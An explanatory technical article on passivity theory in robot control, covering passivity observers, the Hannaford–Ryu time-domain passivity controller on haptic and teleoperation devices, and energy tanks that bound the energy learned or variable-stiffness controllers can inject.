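# Passivity observers and energy tanks around learned controllers

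## Passivity, and why it helps when the other system is unknown

Passivity observers and energy tanks are small programs that sit between a controller and the machine it drives. Many times a second, the controller computes the force the motors should produce. The added program keeps a running total of the energy these commands put into the machine and weakens or blocks any command that would put in more than a set amount. Control engineers devised both for robots that touch things, such as surgical arms, rehabilitation devices and handles that let a person feel a simulated object. More recently, researchers have put them around trained controllers, especially neural networks. Both are based on the theory of passive systems, which can never give out more energy than they held at the start plus what they have taken in.

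Such a theory is needed because of a common failure, in which a controller works well alone but oscillates or runs away when its machine touches or picks up something the designer did not model. *Interaction Stability*, Hogan's MIT lecture notes, opens with a motion controller that becomes unstable when it is coupled to more mass. To see how this can happen, suppose a controller holds an arm of mass m at a target position with three forces: a damping force of d times the velocity, a spring-like force of k times the displacement, and an integral force of g times the displacement accumulated over time, which removes the error that a steady load would otherwise leave. With all three gains positive, the motion dies out only if d·k is greater than m·g. If d = 2, k = 10 and g = 10 in SI units, a 1 kg arm settles because d·k is 20 and m·g is 10. Fixing a 2 kg lump of metal to the arm raises m·g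 to 30, so the arm swings back and forth ever more widely.

Here the designer can compute the load at which the system becomes unstable. A neural policy, a controller that learns in training how to turn sensor readings into commands, has no d, k or g to put into an inequality. In *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023) identify the difficulty of guaranteeing stability as the drawback of learned controllers. Even a perfect description of the network would not be enough, because the designer would also need one of the load. Passivity theory replaces each description with a single fact about that system's energy.

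### Ports, stored energy and the definition

Physical systems affect one another through ports. *Energy in Robotics* (Folkertsma and Stramigioli, 2017) defines a port as a pair of variables whose product is power, such as force and velocity, torque and rotational speed, or voltage and current. A robot arm has at least two ports. The motors drive the joints at one, and the hand meets whatever it touches or holds, which control engineers call the environment, at another.

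Write u for the input at a port, y for the output, and V for some function of the system's internal state that is never negative. The system is passive if one such V exists for which, whatever the input signal and at every time t,

V(t) − V(0) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ y(s)·u(s) ds.

The right-hand side is the net energy that has come in through the port. V is the storage function, often the physical energy inside the system, though Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* that it can also be a generalised energy. Since V cannot fall below zero, the system can never give out more than V(0) beyond the energy it has taken in. A system for which no such V exists is active, meaning it can keep giving out net energy.

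In a simple example, an outside force F acts on a mass m attached to a spring of stiffness k and a damper with coefficient b. At displacement x and velocity v, the stored energy is ½mv² + ½kx², which changes at the rate F·v − b·v². F·v is the power entering at the port, and b·v² is the power lost as heat in the damper. This loss is never negative, so the stored energy rises by at most the energy supplied, as the passivity inequality requires. Folkertsma and Stramigioli simulate the system with no outside force, a mass of 1 kg, a stiffness of 1 N/m and a damping of 0.1 N·s/m, starting from a displacement of 1 m. The initial 0.5 J passes back and forth between spring and mass and drains into the damper, with a little under 0.2 J left after ten seconds. If a motor that pushes in the direction of motion replaces the damper, b is negative and the system is active. A small push then starts a motion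 that could supply energy indefinitely.

Whether a controller is passive depends on the port. MathWorks' *About Passivity and Passivity Indices* describes the three-term controller of the opening example (a PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative) as passive, because its command moves in the same direction as the position error. Folkertsma and Stramigioli list PID joint control among the common non-passive ways of driving a robot. Both are right, because they refer to different ports. The first pairs position error with command, and the product of those is not power. At the port that pairs force with velocity, the integral term adds energy to slow oscillations, and below a frequency of √(g/d) it adds more than the damping term removes. With the numbers above, that frequency is about 2.2 radians per second. Adding mass lowers the frequency of the arm's natural swing, which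 falls into this band at exactly the 2 kg total where the stability condition fails.

Circuit theorists used the idea before roboticists did, for networks of resistors, capacitors and inductors with voltage and current at each port. In 1972 Jan Willems generalised it to dissipative systems, in which any function of input and output may take the place of power. The standard textbook, *L2-Gain and Passivity Techniques in Nonlinear Control* (van der Schaft, 2017), keeps that definition and requires the inequality to hold for all starting states and all permitted inputs. *Dissipative Dynamical Systems* (Willems, 2007) treats the main question as whether a storage function exists for a given system, and ties it to Lyapunov's method, the usual way to prove that a system without inputs stays near rest. The most energy that anyone could extract from a given state is always a candidate storage function,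 and if that amount is finite for every state, the system is passive.

### Joining two passive systems

The practical value of the definition lies in what happens at a joint. Let a robot with storage V₁ touch an environment with storage V₂. The robot's output y₁ is the velocity of its hand. The environment receives that velocity as its input, u₂ = y₁, and pushes back with a force y₂. If some further outside force e also acts on the hand, the robot's input is u₁ = e − y₂. The total power entering the two systems is then

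y₁·u₁ + y₂·u₂ = y₁·(e − y₂) + y₂·y₁ = y₁·e.

The force between robot and environment has cancelled, since whatever one side gives the other receives. Adding the two passivity inequalities therefore gives

[V₁ + V₂](t) − [V₁ + V₂](0) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ y₁(s)·e(s) ds,

so the pair is passive, with the sum of the two stores as its storage function. The argument uses nothing about the inside of either system. Either may be nonlinear, have thousands of parts or lack any known model, and one may add a third passive system by the same steps. It does need a joint that neither creates nor destroys energy. A computer that reads position at intervals and holds its force constant in between can break that condition slightly at every step. Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *Converse passivity theorems*, add a short proof of the reverse: if outside inputs can act on both systems, the combination is passive only if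 each part is.

Califano and colleagues state that passivity implies stability provided that V qualifies as a Lyapunov function, which in practice means that V has a strict minimum at the resting state. With no outside force, V can only stay level or fall, so a system that starts near the minimum remains near it. A puck on frictionless ice is passive and its energy stays bounded, but that energy does not depend on the puck's position, so the puck can slide away forever. A passive system can also build up without limit under a persistent outside force, as an undamped mass on a spring does when pushed in time with its own swing.

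Bounding the response requires some dissipation. A system is output strictly passive if, starting with no stored energy, it always takes in at least ε∫y² of energy for some positive number ε. When such a robot is connected to any passive environment, the same cancellation gives ε∫y₁² ≤ ∫y₁·e. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives √∫y₁² ≤ (1/ε)·√∫e², so the total response is at most 1/ε times the total push, whatever the environment.

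### Stramigioli's converse

In 1988, Colgate and Hogan showed that, for linear systems with one input and one output, no weaker requirement on the robot would guarantee stability with every passive environment. Given a robot that is not passive, they could construct a passive environment with which it is unstable. Stefano Stramigioli published a version for nonlinear systems in 2015. As Folkertsma and Stramigioli restate it, for any non-passive system there is a passive one such that the connected pair's behavior is unbounded.

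The proof constructs a passive environment that makes the coupled system unstable. Suppose the robot is not passive, so that some force signal ū(t), applied at its port, makes it give out energy without limit. Let the environment be a single energy store with state z and energy ½z², connected to the robot through a gearing of adjustable ratio n(t). If w is the velocity at the connection, signed so that force times w is the power flowing into the store, the store obeys ż = n·w and returns the force n·z. Its energy changes at the rate z·ż = n·z·w, which equals the power flowing in, so the store is lossless and therefore passive. Now choose n(t) = ū(t)/z(t). The returned force is then ū(t), which draws energy from the robot, and all of that energy goes into the store. If the store starts with enough energy to keep z above zero, z goes to infinity.

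Two accounts of this theorem differ slightly. In *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, Khong and van der Schaft (2017) describe the 2015 result as showing that, for any constant K, one can define a passive system that extracts more than K in energy from the non-passive one. This follows directly from the failure of the definition of passivity. The Twente proof assumes something slightly stronger, that a single signal extracts unlimited energy. The difference hardly matters for a robot, since a large enough K is enough energy to break any arm.

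Khong and van der Schaft also prove a converse for the bounded-response kind of stability. If one bound on the response holds with every passive partner, the robot must be output strictly passive. They first stated this for every bounded time-invariant system, but the later paper restricts it to a linear time-invariant system plus a passive linear one. A robot under a neural policy is neither, so the 2015 construction is the one that applies to learned controllers.

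Folkertsma and Stramigioli concede in a footnote that an environment with a gearing tailored to one robot's weak spot might never turn up in practice, but add that a second controlled robot could behave like one. Sometimes the environment that causes the problem is ordinary, like the lump of metal in the opening example. However, an active robot may work with everything it ever meets. Khong and van der Schaft analyse a mass with a damping coefficient d, possibly negative, attached to a spring whose extension leaks away at a rate s. For example, with a mass of 1 kg, a stiffness of 1 N/m and d = −0.1, the pair settles when s = 0.2. When s = 0, a perfect spring, it oscillates with growing amplitude, so a test with only the leaky spring would not reveal the instability.

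The interconnection result and its converse don't cover active partners, and people and powered machines can be active. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a survey of robots under remote control, assumes that both the human operator and the environment are passive in order to derive the passivity of the whole system. *Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control* (2021) lists humans and other robots, as well as objects, as possible partners in Stramigioli's theorem, where the same assumption applies to them. Extra damping in the robot lets it tolerate a somewhat active partner. In the mass-and-spring example, a robot with d = 0.5 still settles against a mildly active spring with s = −0.1. More generally, Zanella and colleagues note that contact stays stable as long as the robot dissipates at least as much energy as the environment generates.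 But the designer then has to know how active the environment can get, which isn't necessary when the environment is assumed to be passive.

Stability also does not guarantee safety. A 10 kg arm coasting at 2 m/s with its motors off is passive, yet it carries 20 J into whatever it hits. Califano and colleagues reject the common claim that passivity is necessary for safety, and note that periodic locomotion needs a continuous supply of energy that a purely passive design cannot provide. The people who build these systems disagree about whether designers should require passivity at all.

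### Why a trained policy is not passive

A robot's mechanical parts are passive because links, gears and friction cannot add energy. The motors can, so whether the whole robot is passive depends on the policy that commands them.

A policy that computes force from position alone defines a force field over the workspace. If the force always points downhill on some potential energy, the field is conservative, and a hand that returns to its starting point has gained no energy from it. For motion policies of this kind, *Generation of Conservative Dynamical Systems Based on Stiffness Encoding* (2024) gives the storage function as the robot's kinetic energy plus the potential scaled by a controller gain. Most force fields are not conservative, and nothing in ordinary training steers a network away from the ones that aren't. Suppose the force circles around a point, with a strength of 10 N per metre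 of distance from it. A hand moving with the force around a circle of radius 10 cm feels 1 N along its path and gains about 0.63 J on every lap.

Many policies output a target position rather than a force, and a simple inner controller pulls the arm towards that target like a spring. The inner controller is passive when the target is fixed, but Folkertsma and Stramigioli point out that a moving target opens another port through which energy can enter. If the virtual spring is initially relaxed, with a stiffness of 500 N/m, and the policy shifts the target by 10 cm, the spring gains 2.5 J that no physical system supplied.

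Delay can also make a passive controller lose its passivity, as happens to a PID controller in a MathWorks example. If a virtual spring of stiffness k reacts a time τ late, an oscillation of amplitude A and angular frequency ω gains energy πkA²·sin(ωτ) per cycle, which is positive for any short delay. A policy that works from camera images always has some delay, because each image is slightly out of date by the time the policy acts on it.

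### Metering the port

These faults are hard to find in a network's weights, but they all show up at the port as force times velocity. A wrapper, which is a program that can read those two quantities and change the command before it reaches the motor, can limit the damage without access to the policy.

A digital controller usually holds the motor torque τ constant from one sample to the next. If the joint angle moves from q₀ to q₁ in that interval, the motor has delivered exactly τ·(q₁ − q₀) of mechanical energy. Folkertsma and Stramigioli stress that this is a measurement, not an estimate, and that it holds at any sampling rate, provided that the torque is constant and the position sensor sits at the motor. The wrapper starts with an energy budget, subtracts what the motor delivers and adds back what it absorbs, for instance when it brakes a load. When the budget runs out, the wrapper blocks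 every command that would add energy and lets through those that remove it.

In a test on a small hoist, a motor pulled a 1 kg mass upward with constant torque on an energy budget of 5 J. The mass rose until the budget ran out and then hung still, because the wrapper still allowed the motor to resist sinking, which removes energy from the mass. When someone pulled the mass down by hand, that work went into the budget, and the motor lifted the mass again until it had used up that energy.

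The proof of passivity is nearly trivial, and it holds whatever algorithm computes the torque. The storage function is the remaining budget. All energy that leaves the controller is drawn from this budget, which never goes below zero, so the controller is passive at the motor port. The arm's mechanics are also passive, so by the interconnection result the whole robot is passive at its hand, where it meets the unknown environment. In the terms of the converse, no environment can extract more energy than a bound K that the designer has chosen.

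The energy budget K can be far too large to be safe, because passivity only requires it to be finite. A budget of 1,000 J is enough to bring a 10 kg arm to about 14 m/s. Zanella and colleagues point out that the policy's commands pass through unchanged until the budget runs out, so with a large budget the method only proves passivity on paper. Whether the wrapper protects anyone depends on the size of the budget, which the theorem does not specify.

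A designer could instead try to prove something about the policy before it runs, for example by restricting it to conservative fields. The guarantee then holds for the policy itself, so nothing needs to intervene while it runs. This requires control over how the network is built or trained, and it rules out every behaviour that needs net energy. A wrapper leaves the network unchanged and bounds only what reaches the motors, so the policy can be as active as training made it. The wrapper does not ensure that the policy stays within its energy budget, and a policy that exceeds the budget stops in the middle of its task. The two approaches can also be combined. *Generation of Conservative Dynamical Systems Based on Stiffness Encoding* splits a policy into a conservative part, which uses no energy from the tank, and a remainder that does, so a good split makes the budget last longer.

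Four questions apply to every machine fitted with such a wrapper: which port it meters, what happens when the energy budget runs out, what its designers have proved and on what assumptions, and how much it reduces performance. On the hoist, the wrapper meters energy at the motor. When the budget reaches zero, it removes the lifting force and allows only forces that absorb energy. The proof covers passivity, provided the torque and position readings are correct. The wrapper also limited performance. The mass stopped short of the half metre that 5 J should have lifted it, because the gearbox had turned some of the budget into heat. Folkertsma and Stramigioli also warn that a command cut off when the budget runs out probably jumps.

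## The passivity observer on a haptic handle touching a simulated wall

In 2001, long before the hoist test, Blake Hannaford and Jee-Hwan Ryu metered energy on a haptic handle, a small robot that a person holds and that pushes back as a simulated object would. Surgical trainers and computer-aided design programs use such handles. The controller here is a simulation with a known formula, so one can calculate exactly how much energy it adds and check the wrapper against that figure.

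The usual test object is a wall. A thousand times a second, the computer reads the handle's position. It commands no force when the handle is outside the wall and, like a spring, a force proportional to the depth when the handle is inside. Weir and Colgate, in *Stability of Haptic Displays*, call this the standard haptic task, because most contact with simulated objects reduces to it. A real spring and the handle's mechanism are both passive, but the simulated spring is not, even with perfect motors and sensors and an error-free program.

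### How a simulated spring creates energy

The computer calculates a force from the handle's position at one sample, and the motor holds that force until the next. Because the force lags behind the position, it is too low while the hand presses in and too high while the hand comes out. The hand therefore gets back more energy than it put in.

Suppose the wall has a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the sample time is 1 ms, and the hand moves at 0.1 m/s to a depth of 5 mm and straight back. The hand moves 0.1 mm per sample, so the force changes in steps of 1 N. On the way in, the motor holds 0 N for the first 0.1 mm, 1 N for the next, and so on up to 49 N, and the wall absorbs 122.5 mJ. On the way out, it holds 50 N first, then 49 N, and so on down to 1 N, and the wall returns 127.5 mJ. An ideal spring would absorb and return 125 mJ, but the simulated wall creates 5 mJ with every such press.

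Friction in the handle can absorb this energy. If the friction force is b times the velocity, a hand moving at 0.1 m/s over the 10 mm of travel loses b × 0.1 × 0.01 joules to friction, or 5 mJ when b is 5 N·s/m. A spring of stiffness K leaks ½K(vT)² in a sample of length T, while friction absorbs bv²T. Both scale with v², so the handle stays passive at any speed as long as b is at least KT/2.

Colgate and Schenkel proved a more general version in the 1990s. They described the simulated object by its frequency response H and found that the handle is passive if and only if, at every frequency ω up to half the sampling rate,

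b > (T/2) · Re{(1 − e^(−jωT)) · H(e^(jωT))} / (1 − cos ωT).

For a plain spring, H equals K, the cosine terms cancel, and the condition reduces to b > KT/2. If the program also simulates a damper of strength B, the condition becomes b > KT/2 + |B|, so simulated damping increases the real damping that the handle needs. The program estimates velocity from past positions, so its damping force arrives late, and in a fast enough oscillation it pushes in the direction of motion.

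For more than two decades, the proof lacked a rigorous derivation of an intermediate step. *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound for a Class of Sampled-Data Systems* (Roberts, Moore and Colgate, 2024) supplies that derivation and confirms the condition. It also relaxes the assumption that the person holding the handle is passive, which slightly modifies the bound. Its model still leaves out amplifier and sensor dynamics and noise.

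Position sensors create a smaller energy leak. An optical encoder reports position in steps of size Δ, and the handle can move almost that far without changing the reading, which can leak ½KΔ² of energy. Dry friction of strength f absorbs f·Δ over the same distance, so the wall's stiffness K must also stay below 2f/Δ. In a 2005 experiment that Weir and Colgate describe, this limit was almost a hundred times higher than the limit from damping.

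A designer who wants a stiffer wall can sample faster or build real dampers into the handle, but dampers make the handle sluggish in free space unless the program compensates for them. Another remedy is a virtual coupling, a simulated spring and damper between the handle and the object. The coupling always limits the stiffness the hand can feel. A wall of 10,000 N/m behind a coupling of 10,000 N/m feels like 5,000 N/m, even when the hand's motion would not have caused instability without the coupling.

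### The observer and the controller

Hannaford and Ryu (2001), in *Time domain passivity control of haptic interfaces*, proposed measuring the leak as it happens instead of designing for the worst case. Their passivity observer is a running sum of force times velocity,

E(n) = T · [f(1)v(1) + f(2)v(2) + … + f(n)v(n)],

where f is the force with which the wall resists and v is the velocity into the wall. The sum grows when the hand puts energy in and shrinks when the wall gives energy back. If it falls below zero, the wall has given out more than it received, and −E(n) is the excess.

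The passivity controller is a damper whose strength α the program recalculates at every sample. In each cycle it

1. reads the velocity v(n);
2. calculates the wall force f₂(n) as before;
3. updates the sum, E(n) = E(n−1) + [f₂(n)v(n) + α(n−1)v(n−1)²]·T, so that energy the damper removed in the previous cycle counts as absorbed;
4. sets α(n) = −E(n) / (T·v(n)²) if E(n) is negative, and α(n) = 0 otherwise;
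5. sends the motor the force f₁(n) = f₂(n) + α(n)v(n).

The energy that has entered at the handle after sample n is E(n) + α(n)v(n)²T. If E(n) is negative, step 4 sets α(n) so that this total is zero. Otherwise α(n) is zero and the total is E(n). The total therefore never falls below zero, which proves passivity. As with the hoist, the proof does not depend on how step 2 produces the force.

In the numerical example, v(n) is for now the true velocity during the millisecond in which the motor holds f(n). The observer's reading is 122.5 mJ when the hand reaches the bottom, and it falls as the hand withdraws, to +0.5 mJ when the handle is 1 mm from the surface. There the wall force is 10 N, which would return 1 mJ during the next millisecond and take the sum to −0.5 mJ. The controller sets α to 0.0005 / (0.001 × 0.1²) = 50 N·s/m, which produces a force of 5 N against the motion. The hand feels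 5 N instead of 10 N, and the sum ends at exactly zero. At the next sample the wall force is 9 N, and the controller cancels all of it because the sum is already zero. It does the same at every later sample until the handle reaches the surface. In total it removes 5 mJ, which is the energy the sampling created.

The wall feels normal on the way in and for the first 4 mm of the way out, but the user feels almost no force over the last millimetre, which is the loss in performance here. In the same movement, a softer wall would also lose its last millimetre, though the missing forces would be smaller. More friction in the handle would not help, because the observer counts only the wall's energy. The controller therefore cancels the force even when friction would have absorbed all the leaked energy.

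Engineers call this the series form, by analogy with electrical circuits, because the damper moves at the handle's velocity and its force adds to the wall's. Other devices measure the hand's force and respond with a motion, which suits heavy, highly geared machines that a person could not easily push. These devices use the parallel form, which changes the velocity instead of the force. The output is v₁ = v₂ + βf, with β = −E / (T·f²) whenever the sum E is negative.

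### Tests on the Excalibur handle and a falling arm

*Testing Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Enabled Systems* (Hannaford, Ryu and colleagues, 2002), a University of Washington technical report, gives the most detailed early measurements. The main device, Excalibur, is a handle that moves along three axes, produces up to 200 N and senses position in steps of 0.008 mm. It ran at 1,000 samples per second. The observer measured the combined energy flow to and from the simulated object and the device's own gravity and friction compensation. Friction compensation pushes in the direction of motion, so it adds energy at every step.

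The operator moved the handle at about 200 mm/s into a virtual Lego block with a stiffness of 90,000 N/m. By Colgate and Schenkel's condition, that stiffness would need 45 N·s/m of physical damping. Without the controller, the handle bounced off the block repeatedly, and the observer's sum became more negative with each contact. With the controller on, the handle settled after about 13 bounces. The wall began to put out net energy at around the third bounce, but the controller began to act only after the eighth.

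*Time-domain passivity control of haptic interfaces* (Hannaford and Ryu, 2002), a journal paper on the same device, reports stable contact at stiffnesses above 100,000 N/m, and also with time delays of 15 ms. The method's patent, *Time domain passivity control of haptic interfaces*, describes a test in which the simulation ran only 67 times a second, as a complex model of soft tissue might. The wall had a stiffness of 30,000 N/m, for which the condition requires at least 225 N·s/m of damping. Without the controller, the handle produced force pulses of up to 200 N. With it, there was a single pulse that died away over about a second.

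A second experiment in the technical report had no human operator. Researchers at Korea University locked three joints of a five-jointed arm and let it fall under gravity onto a virtual wall with a stiffness of 45,000 N/m. This is an especially hard case because no hand absorbs some of the energy. Without the controller, the tip bounced about 10 mm above the wall after first contact and kept oscillating; the controller reduced the largest bounce to 2 mm. The team ran the observer on the force and velocity of the tip and, separately, on each joint, and both versions worked. The per-joint version is stricter than passivity requires, since one joint can safely release energy that another has absorbed.

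These experiments show the method works on stiff walls, with one operator at a time and forces computed by a simple program. The number of bounces also depends on the operator, and the report describes single contacts rather than averages over many operators.

### Which velocity goes into the sum

The example treated the velocity for the millisecond ahead as known. In practice, the program calculates v(n) from the last two position readings, so v(n) is the velocity for the millisecond that has just passed. Hannaford and Ryu assumed that velocity hardly changes from one sample to the next, which makes the two values nearly equal.

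The assumption fails when the hand reverses direction. At the deepest point of the example, the program would multiply 50 N by the last inward movement of 0.1 mm and record 5 mJ received. But the hand is already moving out, and 5 mJ leaves during the next millisecond. This 10 mJ error changes the final sum from −5 mJ to +5 mJ, so the controller never acts. Turning more gently does not help, because for a pure spring the recorded sum after a full press and release is always the true sum with its sign reversed. On Excalibur the sum did go negative, so that system was probably giving out energy in other ways too, perhaps through the friction compensation.

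In *Sampled- and continuous-time passivity and stability of virtual environments*, Ryu, Kim and Hannaford (2004) removed the assumption. The corrected observer multiplies each held force by the distance the handle moved while the motor held it, the same exact measurement that the hoist used. That distance is known only afterwards, so the observer adds an estimate for the coming sample, based on the last movement. In the example the estimate is wrong only at the turn, and the next reading corrects it, so the controller acts at 1 mm with 5 N, as calculated above. They demonstrated stable contact on Excalibur at a stiffness of 120 kN/m (their abstract prints the unit as kN·m). Stefano Stramigioli and others had published a related method, *A novel theory for sampled data system passivity*, which couples a simulated system to a physical one so that the pair stays passive at any sampling time.

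### Slow movement and limited force

The controller can remove energy only while the handle is moving, and the slower the handle moves, the more force the controller needs. Removing a 0.5 mJ deficit in one sample takes 5 N at 0.1 m/s, 50 N at 0.01 m/s, and 500 N at 0.001 m/s. The last of these is more than Excalibur's motors can produce.

Velocity readings are also least reliable at low speed. With steps of 0.008 mm and a sample time of 1 ms, the slowest movement that Excalibur can register in one sample is 8 mm/s. When the handle moves more slowly than that, the readings jump between 0 and 8 mm/s, and the division by v² magnifies every jump. The patent treats any speed below 10 mm/s, just above one encoder step per sample, as zero. This reduces the noise, but the sum then omits the power exchanged during slow movement, which could reach half a watt at 50 N and just under 10 mm/s.

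To respect the force limit, the patent's method caps the controller's output and carries any deficit it could not remove into the next sample. With a cap of 20 N, the contact on Excalibur remained stable. But the proof no longer holds at every sample, because the wall can have released net energy while a deficit remains. How long the deficit remains depends on how the hand moves, which the designer doesn't control.

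### Credit from earlier contact

The delay between the third and eighth bounce on Excalibur has a different cause. The observer adds up all the energy exchanged since the start, so energy the wall absorbed earlier counts as credit, and the wall can release that much before the controller reacts. Someone who strokes a sticky virtual surface for a minute and then touches a hard, unstable one may feel it vibrate until the credit runs out. Weir and Colgate compare this to integrator wind-up, in which a controller keeps responding to accumulated error after the situation that produced it has passed.

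Hannaford and colleagues' remedy was to reset the sum to zero whenever the hand seemed to have left the object. Their rule is to reset if the force stays below a threshold for a certain time. They found that the two settings mattered a good deal:

- With a threshold of 0.2 N and a duration of 10 ms, the handle settled after 8 bounces instead of 13, because the controller started about 200 ms earlier.
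- With a threshold of 20 N and a duration of 100 ms, the sum never reset, even during contact, and the credit remained.
- With a threshold of 20 N and a duration of a single sample, one noisy reading was enough to trigger a reset, and contact did not settle any faster.
- With a threshold of 0.00002 N, the controller ran constantly and made free motion feel sluggish.

Resetting the sum is safe when it is positive, because this only discards credit. Resetting a negative sum would erase a deficit left by a force cap, and the proof would fail. According to the paper, the rule builds assumptions about the simulated object into the controller and may not suit every object.

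Reference-energy following compares the sum with the energy the wall should hold. For a spring that is ½Kx², so the observer can distinguish stored energy from dissipated energy. The controller then corrects any shortfall at once instead of waiting for the sum to reach zero. In the example, the wall absorbs nothing during the first 0.1 mm, where a real spring would have stored 0.05 mJ, so the controller adds 0.5 N to make up the difference. It keeps adding 0.5 N on the way in and subtracts about 0.5 N on the way out, except for 1.5 N in one sample just after the turn. The user would hardly notice this, whereas the plain observer does not change the wall's force for most of the movement and then removes up to 9 N at once.

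The smoother correction was one of the reasons for the method. *Time domain passivity control with reference energy following* (Ryu, Preusche and colleagues, 2005) reports that the plain controller stabilised a PHANToM, a commercial handle, but also excited an unwanted response in it. But the method needs an energy model of the object. Without one, Weir and Colgate suggest integrating the calculated force over the measured positions and using the result as the reference.

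Another approach drops the running sum. Ware, Ye and colleagues, in *Experimental Studies on Improving Safety in Haptic and Teleoperation Systems*, attribute sudden, impulsive corrections to this sum and note that a restart or lost data can erase it. Their 2009 controller compares the power entering at each moment with the rate at which the object should be storing energy, and adds damping as soon as the power falls short, so no energy credit can build up. They tested it on a motorised steering wheel at 100 samples per second, with a virtual wall that had negative damping and therefore pushed in the direction of motion. The wheel kept bouncing hard off the wall without the controller, but with it the wheel made one small bounce and then stayed in steady contact.

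This method also depends on a model of stored energy. Without one, the controller would cancel the normal push of a compressed spring, and every wall would feel like putty. The model can be rough, though. When the team shifted the modeled wall by up to 0.1 m from its actual position, the handle and the simulated arm it steered still stayed closer together than they did without the controller. But because the method keeps no running sum of energy, it has no record of energy that escapes while the controller is off, and the controller has to switch off whenever the measured velocity is zero.

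### Two ports: steering a remote arm

In teleoperation, a person moves a handle, a robot arm elsewhere copies the movement, and the handle's motors reproduce the forces the arm meets. The program connecting them has a port at each end, and its observer computes the net energy entering through both, E = T · Σ (f_h·v_h + f_r·v_r), with h for the handle and r for the remote arm. Energy that enters at one end may leave at the other, and only a negative total counts as a fault.

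One damper could in theory remove the excess energy, but a remote arm pressed against a hard wall does not move, and a damper dissipates no energy at zero velocity. Hannaford and colleagues therefore put a damper at each port. If energy is flowing out at only one port, the damper there removes the excess, and if it is flowing out at both, the two dampers share it.

Researchers at the Korean institute KAIST tested this on a pair of two-jointed arms and a steel wall with a stiffness of at least 150,000 N/m. At 23 mm/s, contact was stable without the dampers. At 120 mm/s, the arm hammered against the wall and the sum became more negative with each hit. With both dampers available, contact at 120 mm/s settled within a few bounces (about seven according to the report's text, about three according to a figure caption). In a third test, the arm slid along a slanted wall at 30 mm/s. The controllers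 kept it on the surface, but their output looked like noise because the movement was so slow. A later chapter by Ryu, Kwon and Hannaford, *Stable Teleoperation with Time Domain Passivity Control*, reports the same two results, stable contact with a wall stiffer than 150 kN/m and stable movement along a hard surface. The method assumes that the observer has the readings from both ends at once, which a communication delay prevents.

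The two-port observer's sum can also go negative when the system is stable. In *Time Domain Passivity Approach for Soft and Deformable Environments*, Ryu and Kim (2005) moved the remote arm through empty space. The arm followed the handle well, but the sum kept falling. Moving the arm takes energy, and almost none of it comes in at the handle because the operator feels no resistance in free space. The arm's own friction and inertia take up the energy, so the system stays stable. A controller that acted on the negative sum would stop the arm from following. When the arm pressed on a soft sponge, contact was again stable without the controller, and switching it on distorted the force that the operator felt.

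The fix was to measure the energy that reaches the sponge, using a force sensor at the arm's tool. The controller only requires that the operator put in at least that much energy at the handle, so energy spent on moving the arm no longer counts. The controller's corrections became much smaller, both in free motion and on the sponge. The guarantee covers less than before, because the handle can be passive while the remote arm is unstable. The method therefore relies on the arm's position controller being stable on its own.

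### A neural network in place of the wall

Step 2 of the controller accepts a force from any source, so a trained policy could replace the simulated wall. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that uses a Hannaford–Ryu observer to make a learned policy safe, although such an observer serves as a baseline in a connector-insertion test with a vision-language-action model. These models are large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The closest study found, *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025), compares four kinds of policy, from ones that ignore passivity to ones that guarantee it, on a robot that escapes a maze by touching the walls.

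Several of the remedies above would not carry over easily to a learned controller. The reset rule works because a simulated wall commands exactly zero force when nothing touches it, whereas a network steering an arm through the air commands some force nearly all the time. Reference-energy following and power-only monitoring both require knowing how much energy the controller should be storing, and nobody knows this for a network. Integrating the network's force over the measured positions gives a reference, but that reference includes any net energy the policy supplies, so the passivity controller would correct the sampling error but not the energy added by the policy.

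The plain observer requires no such knowledge, but its energy balance starts at zero. That is enough for a simulated wall, which never has to do net work. A policy that lifts a box or speeds up an arm has to do net work from its first command, and the observer would cancel that command. An energy tank avoids this by giving the controller a store of energy to use.

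## The energy tank on a robot arm that changes its stiffness

A surgeon keeps their arm stiff while a needle breaks the skin and relaxes it once the needle is inside. Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi (2013) gave a seven-jointed robot arm the same ability in *A Tank-Based Approach to Impedance Control with Variable Stiffness*. The robot's stiffness depended on which layer of the body the needle was crossing, and an energy tank kept the arm passive through every change. Researchers still build on this design, and one 2026 paper discussed below uses it as a baseline.

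The arm runs under impedance control, which makes a robot respond to contact like a chosen mass, spring and damper. A virtual spring of stiffness k pulls the hand towards a target, and a virtual damper of strength d slows it down. Write x for the hand's displacement from a fixed target, v for its velocity, m for the mass and F_ext for the force from the environment. The stored energy ½mv² + ½kx² then changes at the rate

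F_ext·v − d·v² + ½·k̇·x²,

where k̇ is the rate at which the program raises the stiffness. With constant stiffness the last term is zero and the arm is passive. When the stiffness rises, the program itself adds energy. At a displacement of 2 cm, a spring of 500 N/m holds 0.1 J and one of 1,500 N/m holds 0.3 J. If the program switches from the first to the second while the hand is 2 cm from its target, the spring gains 0.2 J that no one supplied.

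Repeated changes in stiffness can make the arm unstable. Suppose the program stiffens the spring to 1,500 N/m at each end of a swing and softens it to 500 N/m as the hand passes the target. Softening at the target removes no energy, because the spring is relaxed there. With no damping, a swing that starts at 2 cm reaches 3.5 cm on the other side, then 6 cm, then more than 10 cm.

Turning a stiff direction has the same effect. *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026) describes a layer that adds stiffness to a learned policy, which steers a robot from camera images, and notes that rotating the stiff direction changes the stored energy even when the robot does not move. A 1,000 N/m spring at right angles to a 2 cm displacement holds no energy, but it holds 0.2 J after a quarter turn lines it up with the displacement.

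### From routing energy to storing it

The energy tank grew out of methods for redistributing energy within a controlled robot. *Port-Based Asymptotic Curve Tracking for Mechanical Systems* (Duindam and Stramigioli, 2004) describes a controller that keeps a robot on a curve without prescribing when it must reach each point. The controller divides the robot's kinetic energy into a part for motion in the desired direction and a part for all other motion, and transfers energy from the second part to the first. The total does not change, so the robot remains passive. The controller has no energy store of its own, and the paper contrasts it with an earlier scheme that stores energy in a virtual flywheel.

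Califano and colleagues credit the first energy tank to a 2006 paper by Secchi, Stramigioli and Fantuzzi on correcting position drift between a handle and the remote robot it steers. Cufino, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation*, trace the idea to the 2004 paper. The 2006 date fits better, because a tank's main purpose is to store energy.
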